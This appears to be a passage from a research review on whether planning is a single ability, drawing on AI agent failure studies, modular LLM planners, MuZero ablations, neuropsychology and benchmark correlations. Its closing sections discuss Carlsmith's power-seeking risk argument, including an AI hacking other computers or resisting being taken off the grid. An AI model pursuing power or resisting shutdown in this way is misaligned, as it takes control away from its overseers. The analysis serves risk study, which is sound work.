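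An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief, so they soon got stuck again. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that noticing errors did little to help recovery. However, Wang, Wen and colleagues included only failed runs, and in each one they traced an error that had lasted until the failure, so they could not have found a successful repair of that error.

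Their annotator was Claude, a language model, and no person checked a sample of its work. But for 88 runs, they could compare its answers with earlier human labels of the "decisive" mistake, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. In most of those 11, the agents had recovered from the mistake that people labelled, then failed because of another.

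Some failures have nothing to do with an agent's planning. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection, a model provider's content filter blocked a request and crashed the lead agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the lead for 21 of those 25 failures.

### Why other experiments blame execution

Sinha and colleagues found that models fail at long tasks even when they have the plan. Their result is compatible with these studies because the tasks allowed different kinds of mistakes. Their models added up numbers from a list, so they had no strategy to choose and could not make planning errors. An agent repairing software has to work out what is wrong and how to fix it, and it can make a mistake in doing so before it has carried out many steps. In TRAVERSE, the median first mistake came at about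 step 14 in software repair and step 7 on command-line tasks. Many agents may make planning errors before they have taken enough steps for execution to become the main problem.

Feedback differed too. Sinha and colleagues' models got no signal when a total was wrong, whereas a software test can reveal a bad repair. The researchers also counted different things as errors. In the addition task, any wrong total was an error, even if the model later corrected it. Rahman and colleagues counted a step as an error only if it led away from a solution.

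Researchers could compare the two sources of failure directly by giving agents a correct plan for each software task. If most of the failures remained, execution or monitoring would be the better explanation.

### Monitoring after frontal lobe damage

Some neuropsychologists treat monitoring as a separate function of the frontal lobes. Stuss and Alexander (2007) drew on the effects of frontal lobe damage for the scheme they describe in *Is there a dysexecutive syndrome?*. Vallesi (2012), in *Organization of Executive Functions*, reports that they use "monitoring" to mean checking how well a task is going and changing one's behaviour if necessary. In their scheme, monitoring depends mainly on the right side of the prefrontal cortex, while task setting (forming or selecting the rules for a task) depends mainly on the left. A third function, energization, boosts weakly active processes and depends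 on the upper inner part.

Some of the evidence comes from a reaction-time test in which a person presses a button when a signal appears. If the delay is equally likely to be three, four, five or six seconds, the chance that the signal comes at three seconds is one in four. If it hasn't come by then, the chance at four seconds is one in three, and if it hasn't come by five seconds, it is certain to come at six. Healthy people respond faster after longer waits, apparently because they keep track of this rising probability. Stuss and colleagues found that patients with damage to the right side of the prefrontal cortex did not speed up in this way. Vallesi reports that experiments disrupting the same area in healthy people with magnetic pulses support the link.

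In another experiment, Reverberi and colleagues asked people to work out rules. Patients with left frontal damage had trouble discovering the rules. Those with right frontal damage made more capture errors, which Vallesi interprets as a failure to check whether a rule still applies. These results come closer to a double dissociation between generating an idea and monitoring it.

But the reaction-time test involves no plan or mistake, so it measures something broader than noticing that a step has failed. Vallesi also counts understanding idioms and judging unfair offers as monitoring. He even includes search depth on the Tower of London, although looking further ahead is part of option generation. Because this definition covers so many tasks, it is easy to find monitoring in the right prefrontal cortex, but hard to show that it is a single function.

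A prominent rival theory places error detection in the anterior cingulate, which produces an electrical signal after mistakes. Vallesi objects that in patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, this signal does not differ between errors and correct responses. That suggests the two regions work together, but doesn't show that either detects errors alone.

The proposed signs of each deficit can also appear in the same patients. *Anterior attentional system efficacy in Parkinson’s disease* reports that people with Parkinson's dementia responded more slowly as the wait grew longer, though only on the simpler of two tasks. This should indicate poor monitoring. They also tended to respond when they should not have, which should indicate poor task setting. Dementia affects much of the brain, so they may have had both problems. *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal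 models* adds that even a simple test of switching between tasks may require monitoring, inhibition and several other processes, so a low score does not show which one has failed.

Researchers also disagree about whether the frontal lobes divide up this work at all. *Functions of the frontal lobes* (2011) defends the three-part scheme and states, "There is no central executive." John Duncan, who described goal neglect, argues instead that neurons across a network of frontal and parietal regions adapt to whatever the current task requires. On his view, the same tissue could help make a plan at one moment and check it the next.

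## Planners built from separate parts

If Duncan is right, brain damage may never cleanly separate making a plan from checking it. But engineers can build a planner from separate parts, replace one, and see whether it still plans.

Such a test can show that the work of planning is divisible, but not that a single trained network divides it.

### Stacking blocks

Classical planning software keeps its description of the world apart from the program that searches for a plan. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Inspire or Predict?*, define a classical planning problem as

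P = ⟨s₀, g, D⟩

Here s₀ is the set of facts true at the start, and g is the set of facts that must be true at the end. D is the *domain model*, which lists the possible actions, along with each action's preconditions, the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false. D therefore serves as γ in the formal picture.

Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B is alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it. Three moves build the tower:

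| Move | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to the table | C is on A, C is clear | C is on the table, A is clear | C is on A |
| B onto C | B is on the table, B and C are clear | B is on C | B is on the table, C is clear |
| A onto B | A is on the table, A and B are clear | A is on B | A is on the table, B is clear |

A simple search program tries every possible move, then every sequence of two moves, and so on. There are three possible first moves, ten sequences of two moves and 31 of three, and only one of the 31 builds the tower. Putting B on C first achieves half the goal but leaves C on top of A, so the planner would have to take B off again to free A.

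An engineer can replace any of these parts without changing the others. The search program contains nothing about blocks, so it will plan deliveries if given a domain model that describes trucks and parcels. A faster search program, such as Fast Downward, can use the same domain model. The plan is a list of moves, which a robot arm or a person can carry out. Responding to a dropped block requires a separate monitoring program.

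This approach scales poorly because the number of possible arrangements grows quickly, from 13 with three blocks to almost 59 million with ten. Yu and colleagues therefore split large problems into smaller ones for Fast Downward to solve. When it runs out of time, a language model either chooses among the possible actions or predicts a state that the plan should pass through. Predicting states worked better. Two very different programs can therefore share even the work of generating options.

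### A language model that proposes and programs that check

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that language models should do only part of planning. In their view, the models are good sources of knowledge about which actions are available, but cannot reliably assemble those actions into a plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. People can miss this weakness when they ask for something like a wedding plan and never try to carry it out exactly as written.

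In the LLM-Modulo framework, a language model proposes a plan and outside programs test it, for example by running it through a domain model. If the plan fails a test, the language model tries again. Language models can also help write the domain model, but people have to check it.

If the outside programs are correct, any plan that passes is valid according to the domain model, however unreliable the language model is. But the system will find a plan only if the language model eventually proposes a good one. If each attempt has an independent probability p of being valid, then

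P(at least one valid plan in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Kambhampati and colleagues report that about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans were valid and reached the goal. If attempts were independent, 15 of them would produce at least one such plan 85 percent of the time. On "Mystery Blocksworld", which gives the objects and actions arbitrary names, GPT-4 solved only one of 600 problems without a worked example, so 15 independent attempts would succeed about 2.5 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent. A model that fails a hard problem once will probably fail it again, although feedback from the failed test may help.

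The scores are now out of date. Of the six models compared, Claude 3 Opus did best on ordinary block problems, solving 59 percent without an example. None of the six solved more than one Mystery problem without an example. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, so Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably recalling plans rather than constructing them. But arbitrary names also make it harder to keep track of what each action does, so worse predictions of the actions' effects could explain some of the drop.

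They also argue that a language model cannot do the checking itself. One of their experiments used graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. GPT-4 was no better at checking answers than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers lowered its score, because it rejected some correct ones and replaced them with wrong ones.

### One model in six roles

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, instead used a language model for every part, including the checking. Their Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) is the six-module system that Loconte and colleagues describe. Each module is GPT-4 with its own instructions and usually a few examples.

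| Module | Job | Closest part of planning |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets an intermediate goal | Option generation, in part |
| Actor | Proposes two moves | Option generation |
| Monitor | Rejects moves that break the rules | Monitoring, but before the move happens |
| Predictor | Predicts the position after a move | World model |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many moves remain | Evaluation |
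| Orchestrator | Judges whether a goal has been reached | Monitoring, in part |

Ordinary software calls the modules in a fixed order, looks two moves ahead and stores the goal, so GPT-4 doesn't have to maintain it.

Mondal and colleagues chose this design because language models can often do these jobs separately but fail to combine them. For example, a model may plan a route between two unconnected rooms, yet identify the same route as impossible when asked about it. A system could therefore have all the parts of planning and still plan badly because it doesn't use them together.

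The table shows the percentage of problems solved. In the middle column, GPT-4 worked alone but saw examples with the reasoning written out.

| Task | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with reasoned examples | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 3 disks | 11 | 42 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 4 disks | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Shortest route, 4 steps | 20 | 47 | 95 |
| Deliveries by truck and plane | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.2 | 10.6 | 27.4 |
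| Route after the rewards change | 31 | 54 | 48 |

MAP made about 43 requests to GPT-4 for each three-disk problem, but extra computation probably doesn't explain all of its advantage. When several copies of GPT-4 debated the answer without separate roles, they solved only 25 percent of those problems. Removing the examples lowered MAP's score on Mystery Blocksworld to 8.2 percent. MAP kept an advantage when the smaller Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4 in every role, solving half of the three-disk problems, compared with 29 percent for the best method that used Llama alone.

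Removing modules caused different kinds of failure on the three-disk puzzle:

| Version | Problems solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAP | 74% | 0% |
| Without TaskDecomposer | 50% | 0% |
| Without looking ahead | 32% | 0% |
| Without Monitor | 27% | 31% |

MAP kept to the rules but chose poor moves when it had no lookahead, and it broke the rules when it had no Monitor. This is good evidence that search and rule-checking are causally separable in MAP. Mondal and colleagues call the Monitor the most important module, but the gap between 32 and 27 percent is only about one problem in 24. Any plan with an illegal move also counted as a failure, even if the search behind it was good.

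In one run, MAP failed six problems. Its Actor and Evaluator modules both made mistakes in all six, while its Predictor and Monitor made none. So the same model could predict the results of moves without error and still misjudge how good those results were, though predicting the result of a single move is easy in this puzzle.

*A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) presents MAP's modules as counterparts of processes in particular brain regions. But MAP's success doesn't show that the brain divides planning this way, because its designers chose the division in advance. Their 2023 account also links prediction and evaluation to the same region, the orbitofrontal cortex above the eye sockets, so the comparison gives no reason to think the brain separates those two.

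### Taking planning away from a game player

MuZero, a game-playing system, has separate parts that learn together. One part predicts the next state and reward, another suggests promising moves, and a third estimates the value of a state. A search program uses all three to look ahead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this world model is useful even though it doesn't predict what will appear on the screen.

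MuZero trains its network to suggest the moves that its search favoured. Better suggestions improve the next search, which provides better training. This makes it hard to say how much of the agent's skill comes from learning and how much from planning.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, investigated this by restricting MuZero's search at different stages. They used eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and controlling simulated bodies. A score of 0 matches the performance of an untrained network, and 100 matches that of the full MuZero.

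| When the agent searched deeply | Median score |
|---|---|
| Never | 46.7 |
| Only to choose moves during training | 66.7 |
| Only to work out what the network should learn | 68.5 |
| For both purposes in training, but not in final play | 90.3 |
| Throughout | 100 |

Once trained, most agents did nearly as well without searching, because they had learned to produce good moves directly. Go was an exception. Without search in final play, the agent won 40 percent of its games against a strong amateur-level program, down from 72 percent with search. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up and balancing a jointed pendulum, the score fell to 33.

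Removing planning after training tests whether an agent still needs it, while removing it during training tests whether the agent needs it to become skilled. Brain injury in adulthood is more like removing planning after training, because a patient may keep good habits that she developed by planning.

How much each use of search mattered also depended on the task. In Sokoban, an agent that searched only to choose its training moves scored 0, while one that searched only to work out what to learn scored 69. On Acrobot, the first agent scored 28 and the second about 0. The second agent's low score was partly due to a poor world model, because it earned some reward once the researchers also trained it to predict its observations.

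Making the search shallow did less harm than removing it. Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training still learned to play reasonably well, even in Go and Sokoban. Deeper search helped in four of the eight tasks and hurt in a simplified Pac-Man. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments don't require sophisticated planning, so the results may not apply to harder problems.

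The researchers also swapped out individual parts of trained agents. Replacing the learned world model with a perfect simulator typically raised scores by only about two percentage points. When they replaced the search method with breadth-first search, which examines every move instead of concentrating on promising ones, performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator.

This happens because MuZero learns mostly from positions that its usual moves lead to, so its value estimates are less accurate elsewhere. Suppose its usual move is worth 0.6, and it mistakenly values a bad move at 0.7. Its normal search would hardly consider the bad move, because the network gives it a low probability. Breadth-first search examines both moves and picks the bad one. In Sokoban, this made the agent play much worse than it did with no search.

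MuZero's search and evaluation are separate pieces of software, but an engineer can't freely replace one and keep the other, because training can make one depend on the quirks of the other. Parts that are separate on a diagram are therefore not always causally separable.

The same dependence limited how much planning helped in new situations. The researchers trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Pac-Man mazes and tested them on others. Searching with a perfect simulator helped, but the agents still performed well below the level they could have reached by training on the new kind of maze. Even a perfect simulator could not make up for suggestions and value estimates that didn't suit the new mazes.

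### Whether stronger models make the modules unnecessary

A stronger language model might do by itself what GPT-4 needed MAP's modules to do. A model can learn to do this through training, as MuZero's network did when it learned to reproduce the results of its search. Language models could learn similarly from outside checks. Kambhampati and colleagues note that plans that pass such checks make better training data.

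Single models seem to have overtaken the modular system on the Tower of Hanoi, but they were tested differently. MAP solved only 24 percent of its four-disk problems, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has no modules, was nearly perfect with five disks. MAP had to sort numbers between lists from various starting positions, while Claude faced the standard puzzle, which its training data probably included. Mystery Blocksworld is a better test of whether a model can plan alone, because its unfamiliar names make it harder to recall a solution.

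Outside structure, or a scaffold, still appears to help models on longer tasks. In their 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues report that the same model can complete longer tasks with a better scaffold. They also conclude that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside information. But they consider it an open question how much of an agent's success comes from the model rather than the scaffold.

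Oota and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence, because the same model did better when outside software imposed a kind of plan on it, though some of the improvement came from extra attempts. Stronger models may therefore take over the work of the modules that short puzzles once required, while engineers find new uses for outside structure on tasks that take hours.

A correct outside checker also helps when the model is strong. If a model produces only one invalid plan in 1,000, the checker would still stop that plan. But the checker can't catch problems that its domain model leaves out, such as a step that is possible but dangerous.

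Even if modules became useless, this would not show that planning had become a single ability, because a network could still contain separate mechanisms for proposing moves and checking them. Researchers could test this by finding internal activity that represents whether a move is legal and suppressing it, much as Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a model's representation of the word "rabbit" while it was writing a rhyme. If the model then made illegal moves but still headed towards the goal, rule-checking would be causally separable inside a single network too.

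## The case for a single underlying ability

Even if engineers can take a planner apart, its parts may tend to be good or bad together. The strongest argument that planning is one ability starts from this possibility:

1. People and AI systems that do well on one planning task tend to do well on others.
2. The best explanation is a common cause, such as a general ability that every planning task draws on.
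3. A single measure of that ability is therefore enough to predict how well a person or system will plan.

The psychologist Charles Spearman made a similar argument about the whole mind in 1904. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general factor, *g*, contributes to success on all of them. The best measures of *g* are tests of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Vocabulary tests instead measure *crystallised intelligence*, which is what a person has already learned.

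Godfrey Thomson explained the same correlations differently. He proposed that an intelligence test draws on many separate processes and that the score reflects how well they work on average. Both theories predict positive correlations, so the correlations alone do not establish that there is a single underlying ability.

### General intelligence after frontal lobe damage

The two theories make different predictions about brain damage, which Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010) tested in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*. Suppose an intelligence test measures the average of two abilities, X and Y. A woman who used to score 110 on both has an injury that lowers X to 90, so her intelligence score falls to 100. Healthy people with that score average 100 on both X and Y, so she does ten points worse than they do on X and ten points better on Y. If the injury instead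 lowers one general ability, she should do about as well as they do on both.

The first experiment compared 44 people who had frontal lobe damage with 33 healthy people of similar age and estimated earlier IQ. On a fluid intelligence test of geometric puzzles, the patients averaged 91 and the healthy people 104. The patients also did worse at sorting cards by a changing rule and at thinking of words that begin with a given letter. In a second experiment, 21 of the patients and 25 other healthy people took a wider range of tests. The table shows some of the results, with p-values for the difference between the two groups.

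| Test | Correlation with fluid intelligence | p-value | p-value after adjusting for fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (errors) | −0.61 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Word fluency | 0.56 | Below 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Iowa Gambling Task | 0.51 | Below 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Explaining proverbs | 0.32 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |
| Hotel task | 0.25 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |

On the first three tests, a loss of general intelligence could account for the patients' difficulties. It could not on the last two.

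The Hotel task is the closest of these to planning in the broad sense. It is based on Shallice and Burgess's Six Elements test. Participants have 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as sorting coins and looking up telephone numbers, and cannot finish any of them. Ideally, they would spend three minutes on each. On average, the patients' times differed from this ideal by a total of 585 seconds, compared with 319 for the healthy people.

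The gambling result complicates the earlier evidence about evaluation. Gläscher and colleagues linked poor gambling scores to ventromedial damage, but only eight of the patients in Roca and colleagues' second experiment had any damage there. A low gambling score may therefore reflect the loss of a general ability in one patient and of a specific ability in another.

The evidence for g is also weaker than it first appears. If some patients had lost one ability and others a different one, their differences from healthy people could cancel out across the group. Roca and colleagues checked for this by comparing patients with damage in different places. They found no clear differences, but three of the four groups had only seven or eight people. The fluency result also narrowly missed statistical significance. In another sample, *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid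 Intelligence on Memory* found that frontal patients' fluency deficit remained after the same kind of adjustment (p < 0.001).

### Lifelike tasks that hardly correlate

Tasks that resemble everyday life pose a problem for the first step of the argument. In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) gave three such tasks to 32 people with damage in various parts of the brain and 30 healthy people. One was a shorter Hotel task, and another asked for decisions about short stories. The third measured how much harder it was to switch tasks after a long run of the same one.

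The patients were impaired on all three tasks, and a loss of fluid intelligence did not explain the impairment. Patients who did badly on one task did not tend to do badly on the others. The eight correlations between measures from different tasks ranged from −0.33 to 0.43, with a median close to zero. In a sample this small, a correlation has to be about 0.35 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a moderate link between two of the tasks. The results are still hard to reconcile with one strong ability behind all three.

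The result is also hard to explain if planning consists of a few separate abilities. Smith and colleagues designed the switching task to isolate one demand of the Hotel task, breaking away from a job after becoming absorbed in it, but scores on the two tasks were not clearly related. They suggest that lifelike tasks combine so many processes that damage almost anywhere in the brain can impair performance, for different reasons in different patients.

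### Duncan's explanation of goal neglect

John Duncan, who worked on both these studies, has proposed a mechanism for g. In his account, a person facing a task builds a mental model of its facts, rules and goals, and this model controls what she does. If the instructions are complex, their components compete for limited room in the model. A rule can then stop guiding her behaviour even though she can still recite it, a failure called goal neglect.

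Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, found that fluid intelligence correlated more strongly with this kind of failure than with several standard measures of working memory. The failures depend on the total complexity of the instructions, including rules that do not apply at that moment. This offers a plausible explanation for the second step of the argument. Someone whose task model has little capacity might forget to apply a rule on an errand test and also lose track of a branch while searching for a Tower of London solution.

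Some patients, such as EVR and the architect PF, kept excellent IQs but could not manage their lives. Duncan's explanation, as described in *Binet's Error*, is that intelligence tests measure crystallised as well as fluid intelligence. Frontal damage can reduce fluid intelligence while leaving a patient's knowledge, and much of the IQ score, intact.

The common cause might be one part of planning. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* describes a proposal that executive tasks correlate because they all require people to keep goals active and use them to direct attention. If so, damage to this ability would impair performance on all of these tasks, but other damage could still impair performance on just one.

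The Hotel results don't fit this proposal well. Dividing time among five jobs seems to depend heavily on keeping a goal active, yet general intelligence explained little of the patients' difficulty. Duncan's tests use complicated instructions, while the Hotel task's are simple, so the two may reveal different ways of failing to keep a goal active.

### What the tower puzzles have in common

If planning is one ability, different planning tests should all measure it. The Tower of Hanoi and the Tower of London are the obvious tests to compare, but people may do well or badly on both for reasons that have little to do with planning.

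Miyake and colleagues (2000) investigated the Tower of Hanoi in *Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*. They first gave 137 people nine simpler tasks, three each for switching, updating what one holds in mind, and inhibition. No two tasks had a correlation above about 0.34. This would seem to favour separate abilities, but an unreliable test hides relationships:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

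Two of the updating tasks had reliabilities of 0.31 and 0.42, so even if they measured the same ability, their scores would have a correlation of only 0.36. The researchers therefore used a statistical method to estimate the correlations between the underlying abilities, which ranged from 0.42 to 0.63. A model with three related abilities fitted the data significantly better than a model with a single ability or a model with three unrelated ones.

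The distinction is less certain than this suggests, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation between updating and inhibition ran from 0.30 to 0.96, so the two could be almost the same. *The unity and diversity of executive functions* (Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues, 2018) reports that later analyses have supported inconsistent models, including some with only one factor.

Of the three abilities, inhibition best predicted scores on the Tower of Hanoi. Its standardised coefficient was 0.37 in 136 people, so it accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in scores. Miyake and colleagues' explanation is that people usually choose moves that make the disks look more like the goal, and have to resist this habit when the right move blocks the target peg. These blocking moves made up 33 percent of the moves in the shortest solutions, but 68 percent of people's first errors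 came where one was needed. The researchers conclude that the puzzle, as usually presented, is not really a planning test.

That conclusion may go too far, because looking ahead would also reveal why the counterintuitive move is right. A person might miss that move because she cannot hold back the obvious one or because she has not searched far enough, and the study had no separate measure of search.

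Research on the Tower of London is similarly inconclusive. Unterrainer and Owen describe an experiment in which fluid intelligence was the only significant predictor of scores. In a further analysis, the Tower loaded most heavily on a component that no other test loaded on. The researchers took this component to be planning, but it could equally reflect some peculiarity of the Tower. When another team used five discs and rods of equal length, the Tower grouped with visual and spatial tests instead.

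Unterrainer and Owen also report that spatial working memory and inhibition together explained more than half of the variation in Tower of London scores in a study by Welsh and colleagues. A correlation between scores on the two tower tasks could therefore come from the inhibition they both require. To show that the correlation came from planning, researchers would need to measure inhibition and spatial working memory separately and find that the scores still correlated after accounting for both.

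### One dimension in AI benchmarks

AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) provide stronger support for the first step. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

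In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum, the first principal component, captured about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, so it looks like general capability.

The second component was much smaller, and barely larger than random data would produce. It had high positive weights on "agentic" benchmarks, in which a model acts over many steps, such as The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work, and OSWorld (0.35), which tests computer use. Its largest negative weights were on video and image understanding and the hardest mathematics problems. It was called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

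This is a hint that skill at long, interactive tasks can differ from general capability. But agentic benchmarks test tool use and execution as well as planning. The analysis also estimated missing scores from similar cases, which may have affected how strongly the benchmarks appeared to correlate.

The number of components found also depends on which tests are included. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts an analysis of language models that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one. If no benchmark isolates monitoring or goal maintenance, neither can appear as its own factor, even if it is a separate ability.

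### Shared mechanism, training or scale

Models' release dates can make unrelated abilities correlate. Suppose that a model's score on each of two tests is the average for its year plus a deviation of its own, and that the deviations on the two tests are unrelated. If the yearly averages vary twice as much as the deviations, as measured by standard deviation, the correlation across all models is

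r = 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

Among models from the same year, it is zero.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart will differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations for benchmarks that cover a long period. The time-horizon measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers such a period, and its results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

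The common dimension could have at least three causes. Models might use the same internal mechanism for every task. Developers might train each new model on many kinds of task at once. Or larger models trained with more computing power might be better at everything. The last two causes could raise performance across tasks together even if each task relied on a separate mechanism.

Epoch AI similarly contrasts a "deep" world, in which developers can only raise one underlying ability, with a "contingent" world, in which they must improve each ability separately but do so because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

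Experiments can separate these causes better than correlations can. Researchers could train a model on only one part of planning, such as noticing errors, and see whether its search also improves. To test for an effect of scale, they could compare models of different sizes that had the same kind of training. Sinha and colleagues' results already suggest that size and training affect different things. Larger models handled long histories better but were no less prone to self-conditioning, which the Qwen3 thinking models avoided.

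### Soares on long tasks and persistence

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) gives a reason, independent of test scores, to expect several parts of planning to appear together. He says an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside the system. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might say so of a blender that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

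Soares argues that long tasks in the real world demand this kind of behaviour. A large engineering project, for example, will run into problems that nobody foresaw. To finish it, an AI has to understand the situation, find a way past each obstacle and then return to its original direction. He concludes that an AI that becomes good at such tasks will also become good at pursuing outcomes persistently, a point he calls almost tautological. Success would require four of the six parts at once, namely a world model, option generation, goal maintenance and monitoring.

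One critic of Soares agrees that more powerful AI systems are more likely to want things in this sense, but says he overstates the connection. Soares's example was writing a long series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. The critic points out that a writer could decide what will happen, note it down and then write the hints, which breaks the long task into steps that need little persistence.

Another objection is that a language model can be useful on a long task without pursuing anything itself. A person could supply the persistence by reporting each new obstacle and asking the model for options, as a manager might redirect an employee who thinks only about today's work. Defenders of Soares reply that the person and model together still pursue the outcome, although this arrangement is much safer if people can see and change what is being pursued.

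The two sides disagree partly about what to count as the system. Soares's argument, like the theorem that general agents contain world models, is most convincing when applied to the whole agent. It doesn't show that one component has to do everything. In Mondal and colleagues' planner, for instance, ordinary software stored the goal while GPT-4 proposed and judged the moves.

A task can also be long without requiring persistence. GPT-5 could add up more than 2,000 numbers in one turn, but it met no obstacles, so the result is little evidence of whether it would find another approach if it met one. Obstacles matter more to Soares's argument than the number of steps.

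Newer models can complete longer tasks than older ones, and in Menon and colleagues' experiments they were also better at sticking to a goal. Soares expected this correlation, but models have improved in many other ways since 2023, which could explain it. A better test would take models of the same age and size that differ in how long a task they can complete, and compare how they respond when their usual route to the goal is blocked.

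### When one number is enough

The third step of the argument is that a single measure is enough for prediction. If two scores have a correlation of r, knowing one reduces the typical error in predicting the other to √(1 − r²) of what it would be otherwise. If we treat Epoch AI's median of 0.73 as an ordinary correlation, this fraction is 0.68, so the error falls by about a third. That is useful but leaves plenty of room for a model to be strong on one task and weak on another.

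A measure can predict well without identifying a common mechanism. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that a simple test of adaptability, inspired by developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark. The researchers describe their results as preliminary. Such a test could save time in choosing between models, but the correlation might not hold if developers started training models to pass it.

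Predictions that hold for one kind of planner can also fail for another. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. No single difficulty scale can describe both groups, so a person and a model with the same overall score may fail at different tasks.

The components of planning can correlate across systems and still be separable within each one. The correlation matters most for choosing between planners or predicting how well a new one will perform, especially if the planners differ widely in age or size. Separability matters for explaining a failure, treating a patient, or predicting what will happen when an engineer adds a memory component or removes a monitoring one.

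## What loss-of-control arguments require of planning

A general score can help someone choose between two planners. To judge whether an AI system could escape human control, people also need to know what the escape would involve, because being bad at something the escape doesn't require would not make the system safer.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains one of the most detailed versions of the argument that people could lose control of AI systems. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out six premises about the years up to 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

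| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
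| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5 percent. He calls the numbers unstable, and his low and high estimates give results from about 1 to 40 percent. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

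### What Carlsmith means by planning

The argument's requirements depend on three definitions in its first premise. A system has *advanced capabilities* if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as hacking or political strategy. It does *agentic planning* if it can "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives", using models of the world. It has *strategic awareness* if those models "represent with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining power" over people and the real world.

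Agentic planning is planning in the broad sense because it includes execution. Strategic awareness is a requirement about what the world model covers. MuZero counts as an agentic planner, but a program that models only a Go board has no strategic awareness. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if it tried to stop them from turning it off, and it would use that prediction when making plans.

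Carlsmith's strategic awareness is easy to confuse with a system's knowledge that it is an AI. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs strategic awareness with the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. The two are related, but a system might recognise a test without knowing what it would gain by controlling a power station.

The definitions are undemanding in other ways. A system can meet them without planning all the time, having long-term objectives or storing an explicit formula for its objectives. It doesn't need a single planning mechanism either. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's job with several programs. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. Together the programs do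 agentic planning, even if none of them pursues earnings by itself. His argument would therefore still hold if planning were found to consist of separable parts. A program that only generates plans, without using them to pursue an objective, doesn't meet his definition.

### From a harmful aim to a permanent loss

Carlsmith describes an AI system that is meant to send electricity to two towns but, because its objectives are flawed, sends it to only one during certain storms. This failure could do serious harm, but it would not threaten human control. The danger would be much greater if the system hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when people tried to take it off the grid.

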